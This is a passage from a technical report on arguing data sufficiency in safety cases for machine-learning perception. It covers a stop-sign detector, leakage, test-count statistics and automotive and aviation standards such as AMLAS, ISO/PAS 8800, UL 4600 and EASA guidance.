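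NVIDIA argues the opposite, that a car needs broad training to handle new situations. *Alpamayo-R1* claims that training on many fields gives the model physical common sense that carries over to driving. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports the company's argument that step-by-step reasoning helps in situations outside the training data. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these claims, but the general idea has independent support, since pretraining also helped one of Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors trained only on daytime data perform at night.

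On this view, testing can replace knowledge of the data. But rare failures take many tests to detect, and pretrained models have an additional problem. Verification data must be new to the model, and a carmaker that can't see the pretraining data can't rule out that it included a public test set. The safest remedy is to photograph new scenes after the model's release, which costs money but doesn't require the supplier's cooperation.

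A third group would let the model drive within limits enforced by a separate system. AMLAS already includes monitoring during operation and, where the risk warrants it, a switch to an alternative component, and NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo with a separate safety system called Halos. A conventional program could compare every point of a proposed path with radar readings and brake if an obstacle lay within stopping distance. This check would work the same way regardless of the model's training data. Of the three approaches, this is the most convincing for hazards that a simple sensor can detect.

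To detect stop signs, the monitor needs a sign detector of its own, because radar can't read a sign and a map won't show one that a road worker is holding. The detector's data, as well as its code, has to be independent of the driving model. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super as a single model for more of the development process, and if it both drives the car and labels the images for the monitor's detector, the model and the detector may miss the same sign. The carmaker would do better to train the detector on images that people have labelled, though it would still have to write and check data requirements for those images.

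## Arguing in the safety case that the data was sufficient

Even if a carmaker writes data requirements, collects images that meet them and documents every label, an assessor can still ask why this is enough. The carmaker has to answer with an argument in the safety case. AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a template that developers complete with the details of their own component.

### The AMLAS pattern for data

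The argument pattern is a tree of claims. At the top, developers claim that the data they used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues divide this claim into one about the data requirements and one about the datasets.

| Claim | Evidence | For the stop-sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements | A justification report, which may need expert review and statistical analysis | Reasons to believe that DR1 to DR5 are the right requirements and that none is missing |
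| The datasets meet the data requirements | Validation results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | A comparison of cameras, image counts for each combination of conditions, checks of random boxes |

Developers must also explain why these four properties are the right ones to check.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A component must identify conditions in scans from UK hospitals, which use four models of MRI machine. The data requirement is that the training set include scans from all four models, and the evidence is that it does. Anyone with the files can check this, but only experts can judge whether the model of the machine is the difference that matters. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied used differences between hospitals that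 nobody had listed in advance.

Developers can't apply the pattern exactly as written. Its top claim covers the development, internal test and verification data, but Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because its collectors deliberately favour difficult cases. A team should therefore write separate requirements for each dataset. Chen and colleagues object that AMLAS relies on manual work and that its evidence takes a lot of effort to produce, which is a burden for a team that retrains its network every month.

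### Why the claim about the requirements is weaker

A team can show that its images meet DR5 by counting them, but counting can't show that DR5 is the right requirement or that the list doesn't also need one for hand-held signs. Expert reviewers can judge this, but they may overlook the same thing as the engineers who wrote the list. Statistical analysis helps a team judge whether it has enough images. If doubling the number of night images no longer improves the score at night, the team has some reason to stop collecting them, but it still doesn't know which kinds of image are missing. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers have not done enough to turn dataset properties into measurable requirements with evidence that others can verify.

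The claim is also that the requirements make a safe model *possible*. A model that has passed its tests is the most direct proof of this. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, a short page of guidance on autonomous systems, calls for enough data to ensure that the trained algorithm satisfies its safety requirements, and for performance that is not much worse in testing than in training.

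A team can reasonably use test results to argue that the training data was sufficient, but then that claim no longer gives independent support to the results. If neither the training set nor the test set contains hand-held signs, the detector could pass and the team could conclude that the training data was sufficient without noticing the omission. The results also apply only to the tested network, since another network trained on the same data may behave differently.

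Recording and answering the reasons for doubting the experts' judgement makes it easier to inspect, and Chen and colleagues require this for self-driving cars. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, call such reasons defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a labelling instruction to skip hand-held signs. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as a missing record of who checked the labels. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside specialists to find defeaters in their own templates. This is good practice, although such workshops can still miss some defeaters.

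### Keeping the test data independent

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for test data. Developers must not have used it to build the model, it must represent the intended use, and its labels must be correct.

Picardi and colleagues meet the condition on use by having a separate team assemble the verification data and withhold it until the developers have finished the model. Otherwise, a developer who learned that the detector had missed a sign behind a lamp post would naturally add similar images to the training set. The detector would improve, but its verification score might rise more than its ability to find signs behind other things.

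Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. The same photograph may be in both sets, or the sets may contain neighbouring frames from one drive. Suppose 80% of the test images show junctions that also appear in the training set. The detector finds the sign in 99% of those images and in 82% of images from new junctions. Its overall score is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 82% = 95.6%

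which satisfies SR1, although a car on unfamiliar roads would get 82%.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found this kind of overlap in two public driving datasets used for online mapping, in which a network maps the nearby road from the car's current sensor data. The recording cars often returned to the same streets, and the datasets' creators had divided the recordings by time rather than by place.

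| Dataset | Area | Validation samples within 5 m of a training sample | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | About 5 km² in Boston and Singapore | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| Argoverse 2 | About 17 km² in six US cities | 45.0% | 41.9% |

A network could score well on such a test by recognising a building and recalling its map. The researchers split both datasets again by location, which reduced the overlap to about 1% for nuScenes and to zero for Argoverse 2. They also made stricter splits that keep whole cities apart. Some existing methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision when trained and tested on the new splits. Some of the drop on the city splits may come from differences between the cities rather than from memorised streets.

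The new splits also changed which design choices seemed to help. For example, training a network to estimate depth as an extra task seemed less useful than before. Leakage can therefore lead developers to choose the wrong design as well as overrate the one they have.

The original split by time makes sense for detecting vehicles, because a car seen in one recording has usually moved by the next visit. Stop signs stay where they are, so a stop-sign detector is more like online mapping, although the 45-point loss is not an estimate of how much leakage would change its score. A team building a car for sale to the public should keep each junction in only one dataset. For a shuttle that always follows the same route, images of that route taken on other days are a fair test.

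### How many tests without a failure

Even with independent images, a perfect score on a small test proves little. If a detector fails on a share p of images, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that wants 95% confidence chooses n so that this chance is no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
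| --- | --- |
| 5%, the miss rate that SR1 allows | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small rates, n is about 3/p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The table of operating conditions for the stop-sign detector has 1,728 combinations. To rule out a 1% failure rate in each one separately, the team needs 299 × 1,728 = 516,672 independent images with no failures. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about 86 combinations would pass by luck. To limit the chance of any such false pass to 5%, the team needs 1,040 images per combination, or about 1.8 million in total.

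Good detectors can also fail this test. A detector that fails on only 0.1% of images has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests, so it would fail in roughly 447 combinations. The team can allow one failure if it raises the number of tests to 473, and this detector would then pass 92% of the time in each combination. The team has to choose the rule before testing starts, because if it keeps adding images until the result looks acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence.

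Ruling out a 1% failure rate for each pair of levels takes fewer images. Covering every pair once takes at least 16 images, so the total is at least 16 × 299 = 4,784. Like pairwise coverage, this approach can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent, the images are a random sample of the conditions in question, the labels are right and the network doesn't change. Independence usually fails first, because successive video frames are nearly identical. If 299 frames come from ten drives, and the detector finds the sign in either every frame of a drive or none, the team has only ten tests. Ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%. Frames are rarely that alike, but the number of frames still overstates the evidence. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but covers only 1.7 times as many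 60-metre squares of road.

Formulas for confidence don't account for this problem if their only input is a count. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. From these counts, the method assigns 0.9558 to belief in the performance claim, 0.0434 to disbelief and 0.0008 to uncertainty. It would assign the same values if every cone had stood in the same car park. The researchers therefore add uncertainty to allow for what they don't know about the dataset's quality, which is sensible, but somebody has to choose how much to add. Even if all 2,440 results were independent, they would not quite establish a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

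### Representative or balanced data

A representative test set has the same mix of conditions as the road, so its average score estimates how often the detector will fail in use. A balanced set has enough images of each condition to measure the detector's performance in rare ones. One set can't do both well unless the conditions are equally common on the road.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses a network that tells cats from dogs to show how much the mix of test data affects measured accuracy. The network is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have got 90.7% if they had weighted their cat and dog results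 by each animal's share of the population, just as developers can weight day and night results by their share of driving.

A team can therefore collect a balanced set and correct the average afterwards. Suppose 1% of a car's frames are dark and its detector finds 95% of signs both by day and at night. The margins below are for 95% confidence.

| 10,000 independent test images | Margin for the night score | Margin for the overall score |
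| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative, with 100 from night | ±4.3 points | ±0.4 points |
| Balanced, with 5,000 from night | ±0.6 points | ±0.6 points after weighting |

Balance makes the night score seven times as precise, with little loss overall. But the weights depend on how often each of 1,728 combinations occurs, which few teams know. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes that engineers state how common each level of each factor is and describe how the factors depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the frequencies of the combinations. This is much less work than estimating them all directly, though errors in the description carry over into the weights.

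Weighting corrects how much each condition counts towards the overall score, but not how the images within each condition were chosen. If the assurance team filled the "heavy fog" bin with the hardest foggy scenes it could find, weighting the score won't give the failure rate in ordinary heavy fog. The team needs a random sample to estimate that rate and a separate set of hard cases to look for failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* goes too far in dismissing combinatorial test results as invalid without information about frequencies. The average score from such a test may mean little, but the test can still reveal real failures, such as a missed stop sign.

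Even a correctly weighted average can hide a rare condition in which the detector always fails, so the team still needs a minimum score for each condition.

Balancing the training set creates a label shift between training and the road. If half the training images contain a stop sign but only 1% of frames on the road do, an output that means a 90% chance of a sign in training means about 8% in use. Developers therefore have to adjust the confidence threshold.

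### Arguing from the data

If the training set contains 500 varied images of signs half hidden by branches, engineers have some reason to expect the detector to find another, even on a street where nobody has tested it. Test scores alone don't explain why the detector should work there. A review of the data can also expose a gap before anyone trains a network, as Gauerhof and colleagues showed when they checked a pedestrian dataset against their 14 requirements.

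The main gap is that nobody can calculate a failure rate from the contents of a dataset. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to quantify confidence with their Bayesian network, which combines the completeness of the data, the sufficiency of the ODD, the model's uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests. They assess training and test data separately, which is useful because a good training set can't make up for a poor test set. But the result depends on the network's conditional probabilities, so an assessor would need to know where each one came from.

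### Arguing from measured performance

Engineers can test what the detector does without knowing why it does it, and compare the result with a target for the whole system. Kläs and colleagues do this for a stop-sign detector on public streets in Germany. In their example, they want 99.99% confidence that the detector misses at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. With 100,000 test images, all containing a stop sign, the detector must miss fewer than 149.

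They then include other sources of risk and protection. They assume that the car is outside its ODD 0.05% of the time, for instance in France, and count every such use as a failure. A monitor that recognises doubtful outputs catches at least 30% of the misses, and a GPS check detects about half of the use outside the ODD. The table shows the highest miss rate that the tests need not rule out.

| What the calculation includes | All labels correct | One label in 1,000 wrong |
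| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the ODD as well | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The monitor as well | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| The GPS check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Label errors have a large effect because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one could hide a miss. In the simplest case, one wrong label in 1,000 means the number of misses must be below 64 instead of 149, and two use up the whole allowance. Penquitt and colleagues checked four datasets and found that at least 2.4% of the large, clear objects in each had no label. Those figures are for other tasks, but they suggest that a team would need unusually careful labelling to make this argument. Kläs and colleagues don't quantify the other two conditions for test data, so a biased sample or repeated frames could still undermine the result.

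Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works from a system target down to a requirement for the network. His example warns pilots when an aircraft taxis towards an area marked by a No Entry sign. The probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability p,

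P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A miss rate of 10% per image gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the system meets its target up to a miss rate of about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%. To keep the measured error within half the difference between 10% and 12.4%, he calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent samples.

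This is a clearer route from system safety to a network's score than AMLAS offers for its mean average precision of 0.90. Its weakness, again, is that it assumes the images are independent. A network that misses a faded sign in one image will probably miss it in the next eleven. If it misses the same tenth of signs in every image and never misses the others, it still meets the 10% requirement, but the system fails to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent and says engineers can use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. They must also test complete approaches to signs, and showing a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes 14,978 independent approaches without a failure. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

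Engineers can extend a test result to some untested inputs by formal verification, which proves mathematically that the output stays correct for every input in a defined range. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which adds a mathematical model of fog to each verification image and finds how much fog the network tolerates. The proof covers every level of fog up to that limit, but only for the scenes in the verification set and for fog that behaves like the model. Such methods also don't yet scale to many of the networks industry uses.

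The main weakness of arguing from performance is that very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate directly. The lane-keeping system that Shahbeigi and colleagues studied is allowed a probability of leaving its safe area of no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating this directly takes about 300 million hours of failure-free driving in conditions that match future use.

### Arguing from the architecture

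Engineers can instead accept that the network will sometimes fail and show that the rest of the system prevents harm. One of Bloomfield and colleagues' templates adds guards around the network to monitor the environment and the system's health and behaviour, along with recovery actions for when a guard detects a problem.

Using two channels can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose each channel misses one stop sign in 100, and the car stops if either finds the sign. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in 10,000 times. A team would need 299 failure-free tests of each channel to show a miss rate of 1%, instead of about 30,000 failure-free tests of a single channel to show a rate of 0.01%.

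The saving depends on the channels failing independently. If one in ten of the signs that the first channel misses is hand-held, and the second channel misses every hand-held sign, both fail on at least one sign in 1,000, ten times the calculated rate. Kläs and colleagues recommend monitors for unfamiliar conditions but doubt that engineers can quantify their success in a safety case, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the ODD. They make an exception for simple checks such as GPS position, whose effect engineers can estimate.

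Testing both channels together would answer the question, but it would take the 30,000 tests that the second channel was supposed to make unnecessary. Otherwise the team needs evidence that the channels fail for different reasons. Using a different kind of sensor in each channel is good evidence, where that is feasible. If both channels are trained detectors, the assessor has to check how each team built its dataset, especially whether the images came from different drives and whether the labellers followed different instructions for hand-held signs.

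## Data requirements in road vehicle and aviation guidance

An assessor needs a standard for judging how a team built its dataset. The car and aviation industries both have safety standards, but most predate trained networks, and the newer documents on machine learning leave many decisions about data to the developer. The industries also differ in who certifies a new design. An aviation authority must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. European authorities approve types of car in a similar way, but in the United States carmakers certify their own cars.

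### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave open

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, for instance because of a short circuit or a programming error. A detector trained without images of hand-held stop signs can miss one even when its camera, code and processor all work as designed. Since nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense, the standard does little to help developers prevent this failure.

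It does help them word a requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm use its criteria to review dataset requirements. Each requirement should be unambiguous, cover a single matter, be consistent with the others, and be feasible and verifiable. The stop-sign requirement DR1, for "sufficiently representative" images, would fail this review. DR4, for equal numbers of each sign, would pass, even though a dataset with one image of each sign satisfies it.

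ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm can't handle the situation. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, and developers try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios. For the stop-sign detector, heavy fog would be a known hazardous scenario, while a sign held by a road worker would be an unknown one until somebody thought of it or a test revealed it.

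This describes the problem well, but developers still have to decide how many images of a known scenario the network needs and what evidence would show that few unknown scenarios remain. An engineer asked Heyn and colleagues how much of the data should be recorded in darkness, and neither standard gives a percentage.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals directly with AI in road vehicles. ISO charges for the text, but Abbaspour and colleagues summarise its material on datasets. They report that it divides a dataset's life into six phases. The right-hand column shows how each phase applies to the stop-sign detector.

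| Phase | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Derives dataset requirements from the safety requirements and the ODD | Ask for signs at up to 80 metres in each level of fog |
| Design | Plans sources, records and the division into sets | Choose streets to film and decide which fog to simulate |
| Implementation | Collects, generates, cleans and labels the data | Film the streets and draw the boxes |
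| Verification | Checks the dataset against its requirements | Count the foggy images at each distance |
| Validation | Checks that the dataset suits its intended use | Test in realistic scenarios whether a detector trained on it works |
| Maintenance | Monitors operation and updates the dataset | Add a new sign design |

Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to implementation, the right arm runs up through the checks, and each check refers back to a phase on the left. Verification and validation are separate checks, so the filtered German images that Paterson and colleagues proposed for a British stop-sign detector could pass verification and still fail validation on British roads.

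The specification also recommends a safety analysis of the first three phases, and Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four established methods for this. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item in a plan. For "night images of stop signs", the team would consider the possibility of having none, too few, or some with wrong labels. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure, such as a missed sign, to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from a mistake, such as a batch of frames left unlabelled, to its effect on the car. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between parts of the system, including the training process.

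None of these methods reliably finds a condition that nobody has listed. Guide words must be applied to an item, and fault tree analysis requires a hazard that somebody has already defined. Still, a team that starts from "the car drives past a stop sign" and asks where stop signs can appear has a fair chance of thinking of a road worker holding one.

### Nine properties and three invented thresholds

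Abbaspour and colleagues also derive requirements from nine dataset properties. They explain only completeness and independence in detail, so the questions below about the other seven are based on the ordinary meanings of the words.

| Property | A question it could raise about the stop-sign dataset |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How close are the boxes to the edges of the signs? |
| Completeness | Does the dataset show every listed level of fog, and has somebody filled in every field? |
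| Correctness | Is every object labelled "stop sign" really one? |
| Independence | Do the training and test images come from different streets and drives? |
| Integrity | Has anything corrupted or altered the files? |
| Representativeness | Is the share of night images close to the share on the road? |
| Temporality | Are the images recent enough to show current sign designs? |
| Traceability | Can the team link each image to its source and to a requirement? |
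| Verifiability | Can somebody outside the team check the answers? |

Independence is a welcome addition to the four properties in AMLAS because leakage can greatly inflate a score. Balance, which AMLAS includes, is missing, so a team that aimed only for representativeness could end up with very few night images. However, Abbaspour and colleagues note that developers can add properties to suit the application.

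By their account, the specification's principles imply that file compression must not remove safety-critical information, and developers need to compress the training and test sets in the same way to avoid a distribution shift. This matters for the stop-sign detector because JPEG, the most common format for photographs, compresses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a sign 80 metres away may be only 16 pixels wide. A compression setting that doesn't change the average score could still blur the signs that matter most for SR1.

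Abbaspour and colleagues wrote three numerical requirements of their own to show how a team might verify a dataset. The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames. The training and validation sets for a network that labels every pixel must have at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Pedestrians in the annotated samples may be at most 70% hidden.

A computer can check the first two in seconds, and the annotation check catches real mistakes. In one test case, a dataset fails the check because only 9,500 of its 11,000 images have annotations, so the team learns that 1,500 images missed the labelling step.

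The figures are much less convincing as measures of safety. At 30 frames per second, 2,200 frames are 73 seconds of video. Ten thousand annotated images from one sunny afternoon would meet the second requirement. Even 10,000 images spread evenly over the stop-sign detector's 1,728 combinations of conditions would provide fewer than six for each. Abbaspour and colleagues write that reviewers make sure the number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they show no calculation. The 70% limit is only a maximum, so a dataset with no hidden pedestrians would comply. They also test the limit with values of 69.9% and 70.1%, which no labeller could tell apart by eye.

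Their ratings of existing datasets are more informative. They rated four collections of real driving data (KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X) and found that none addresses completeness or representativeness more than partially. They rated KITTI as explicitly addressing correctness, but Penquitt and colleagues found that even its large, clear objects sometimes lacked labels, so such a rating is weak evidence that a dataset is correct.

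### UL 4600

The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. The standard requires developers to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including training and test data. It sets no pass mark for safety, so developers can choose any measure of completeness that they can defend.

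This suits a field where nobody knows the right number, and the lists can remind a team of what it has forgotten. However, the result depends on the assessor. One might accept 100% coverage of a coarse table of conditions, while another might ask why the table omits distance.

### What EASA's concept papers require

In Europe, the main guidance for aircraft comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It has published a series of concept papers on machine learning, which describe what it expects from applicants until formal rules exist. The titles of the first two are easy to confuse. Issue 1, which EASA published in 2021 as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist a person. Issue 2, from March 2024, is called *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* and adds systems that cooperate with a person. (These levels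 describe how much the system does by itself. They are separate from the software levels A to E in DO-178C, which describe how severe a failure would be.)

Issue 1 already named the completeness and representativeness of datasets as a main challenge. In both issues, data management is part of "learning assurance", the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under objectives DM-07 and DM-08, manufacturers applying for certification define quality requirements for their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them. They also document every step from the raw data to the final network so that an auditor can find the cause of a fault.

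The most demanding passage describes how EASA expects applicants to meet DM-08. The test data must cover the whole ODD and be complete and representative to the "necessary level". Stefani and colleagues, who tried to meet this demand in a collision-avoidance study, object that EASA has not determined how applicants should demonstrate that level.

EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into hypercubes, which are boxes in more than three dimensions, and checking how much data each contains. This becomes less practical as the number of parameters grows. Five parameters with ten bins each give 100,000 boxes, and a simulator that ran one encounter per second could visit each box once in about 28 hours. Ten parameters give ten billion boxes, which would take the same simulator 317 years.

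Stefani and colleagues take the demand to mean that every box must contain at least one data point, however rare its conditions, unless the developers can show that the box is impossible or irrelevant to safety. This is the safest reading for an applicant, but "necessary level" suggests that the amount of data can depend on the application. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant could leave out very unlikely combinations if the authority accepts this, so in practice the two have to negotiate what "whole" means.

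It is also difficult to make the same test set both complete and representative. If a combination of conditions occurs in one frame in a million, a purely representative set needs about three million independent frames for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Applicants will therefore usually have to collect rare cases deliberately.

In their joint report ForMuLA, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed checking completeness by dividing the ODD into subspaces and confirming that each contains enough examples. Stefani and colleagues point out that the report's demonstration only crossed mission types with operating environments, and that people judged the result by looking at the distribution. The report doesn't specify how fine the subspaces should be.

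It also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses each slice once. With ten samples and three parameters, this method reaches all 30 slices but only 10 of the 1,000 combinations. It spreads a small number of tests well, but it can't establish that the whole ODD is covered.

Another objective, LM-04, comes closer to a numerical demand on the amount of data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it calls for quantifiable limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. For a finished network and n independent test images drawn at random from operation, a simple limit of this kind is

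true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With δ at 5%, 10,000 images give a margin of 1.2 percentage points, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. The formula converts a margin into a number of images, but somebody still has to choose the margin. It also says nothing about rare conditions separately, because it limits only the average.

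### MLEAP and the missing measure

EASA managed a two-year, EU-funded research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), carried out by a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA describes the project's aim as finding concrete ways for applicants to comply with learning assurance. One of its three topics was the completeness and representativeness of data, and the others were generalisation and robustness.

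The final report doesn't seem to have settled what a complete dataset is. Stefani and colleagues (2026) still find no standard engineering method for getting from a description of the ODD to evidence that the data covers it. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking how applicants selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. These are sensible opening questions, but EASA gives no measure of completeness, so authorities still have to decide whether the answers are good enough.

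EASA has responded to this uncertainty by limiting what it will approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in software at Levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An applicant also can't claim a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system. This appears to rule out the design in which Dmitriev and colleagues combined two Level D networks to reach Level C. Limiting the possible harm is reasonable while nobody can measure completeness well, but it doesn't help an applicant at Level C decide how much data to collect.

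### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA is now turning the guidance in its concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. The most important change for developers is that data requirements that applicants could once discuss as expectations may become part of the rules.

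The proposal sets general standards for systems at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may work with little or no human intervention. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the results of its own actions, usually in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to check. A reviewer would instead have to check which situations the simulator could produce, how often they occurred during training, and how closely the simulator resembles real flight.

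Data is a smaller problem for symbolic AI because people can write down its rules and compare them with requirements, much as they do for conventional software. Testing still requires cases that cover the operational design domain (ODD).

### The unfinished joint standard

Aircraft manufacturers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both European and American authorities accept. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

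The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing the standard, and there is no sign that the standard has come out. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* moved the date to the third quarter of 2026, and *WG-114*, the undated web page for EUROCAE's half of the committee, lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026. The number of comments helps explain the delay. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800, and EUROCAE held its own consultation that summer.

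SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft of the aviation guidance. The first edition covers only offline supervised learning, up to Level C. Developers set data quality requirements at the system level, so the aircraft function determines what the dataset must contain. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the draft's data management process covers quality criteria, collection, preparation and the division into training, validation and test sets. A separate process then verifies that the datasets meet their requirements.

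The presentation also describes a deployed network as either correct or incorrect. This makes sense for a network that fails on some inputs if the requirement states the permitted failure rate. For example, a network that fails on 1% of images is correct if the requirement allows a 1% failure rate.

EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's rulemaking, and wants it to reflect the range of industrial practice and to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more fundamental objection, that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network.

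The FAA's position has some merit, because a perfectly managed dataset doesn't guarantee a good network. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the same process and dataset can produce networks that behave differently. But dropping the process requirements would also be a mistake, since tests of the finished network can't reveal that the test images came from the same flights as the training images.

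### How the FAA approaches data

The FAA has not published detailed rules for datasets. It prefers to agree on suitable evidence for each project. Its discussions with industry have produced six characteristics from which applicants are to derive requirements. Most concern the network's output, such as its expected error and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. The sixth, data completeness, requires the developers' data to cover the domain of valid input values.

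No one could meet this requirement literally for images. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, a 121-digit number. Applicants would instead have to describe valid images by conditions such as fog and distance, and the result would again depend on which conditions they chose.

The characteristics also include a definition that could mislead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, "intended behavior" means the network's output for any input inside the ODD, and "unintended behavior" means its output for any input outside it. By this definition, missing a stop sign in ordinary daylight would be intended behavior. The FAA's measures of error would count the miss as an error, but a safety case should use the words in their everyday sense.

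The first project avoided most of these problems. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of an algorithm that takes a lot of computing. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the function complies with the regulations. The function is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins could presumably run the original algorithm to get the right answer for any valid input, so filling a gap in the data would take only computing time. No such algorithm exists for finding a stop sign in a photograph, so the project is a weak precedent for camera systems.

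Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, mainly worry that without a common standard, a manufacturer might have to demonstrate a dataset's completeness one way for EASA and another way for the FAA. They suggest that the authorities run joint pilot projects and that companies prepare for the stricter requirement on each point. Their employers would save money by avoiding this duplication, but it is also a safety problem, because money spent on presenting the same data twice can't be spent on more data.

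### Who decides that a dataset is complete

The table compares the two industries on this question. The last row is a proposal from researchers.

| Source | Who decides | Measure of completeness | Numerical threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it | The developer, with reviewers | The developer's own dataset requirements | None given; 2,200 frames and 10,000 images are their own examples |
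| UL 4600 | The developer, subject to independent assessment | Whatever the safety case can justify | None |
| EASA, Issue 2 | The applicant proposes and EASA accepts or refuses | Coverage of the whole ODD by the test data | None; the "necessary level" |
| FAA | The applicant proposes and the FAA agrees case by case | Coverage of the valid input values | None |
| Stefani and colleagues | The applicant, following their method | Share of relevant boxes with at least one data point | 100% |

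In both industries the developer proposes the measure. The main difference is that an aviation applicant must persuade an authority that can refuse approval, while an American carmaker can decide for itself that its dataset is complete. The industries are otherwise closer than they appear from their separate standards, since the committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS and UL 4600.

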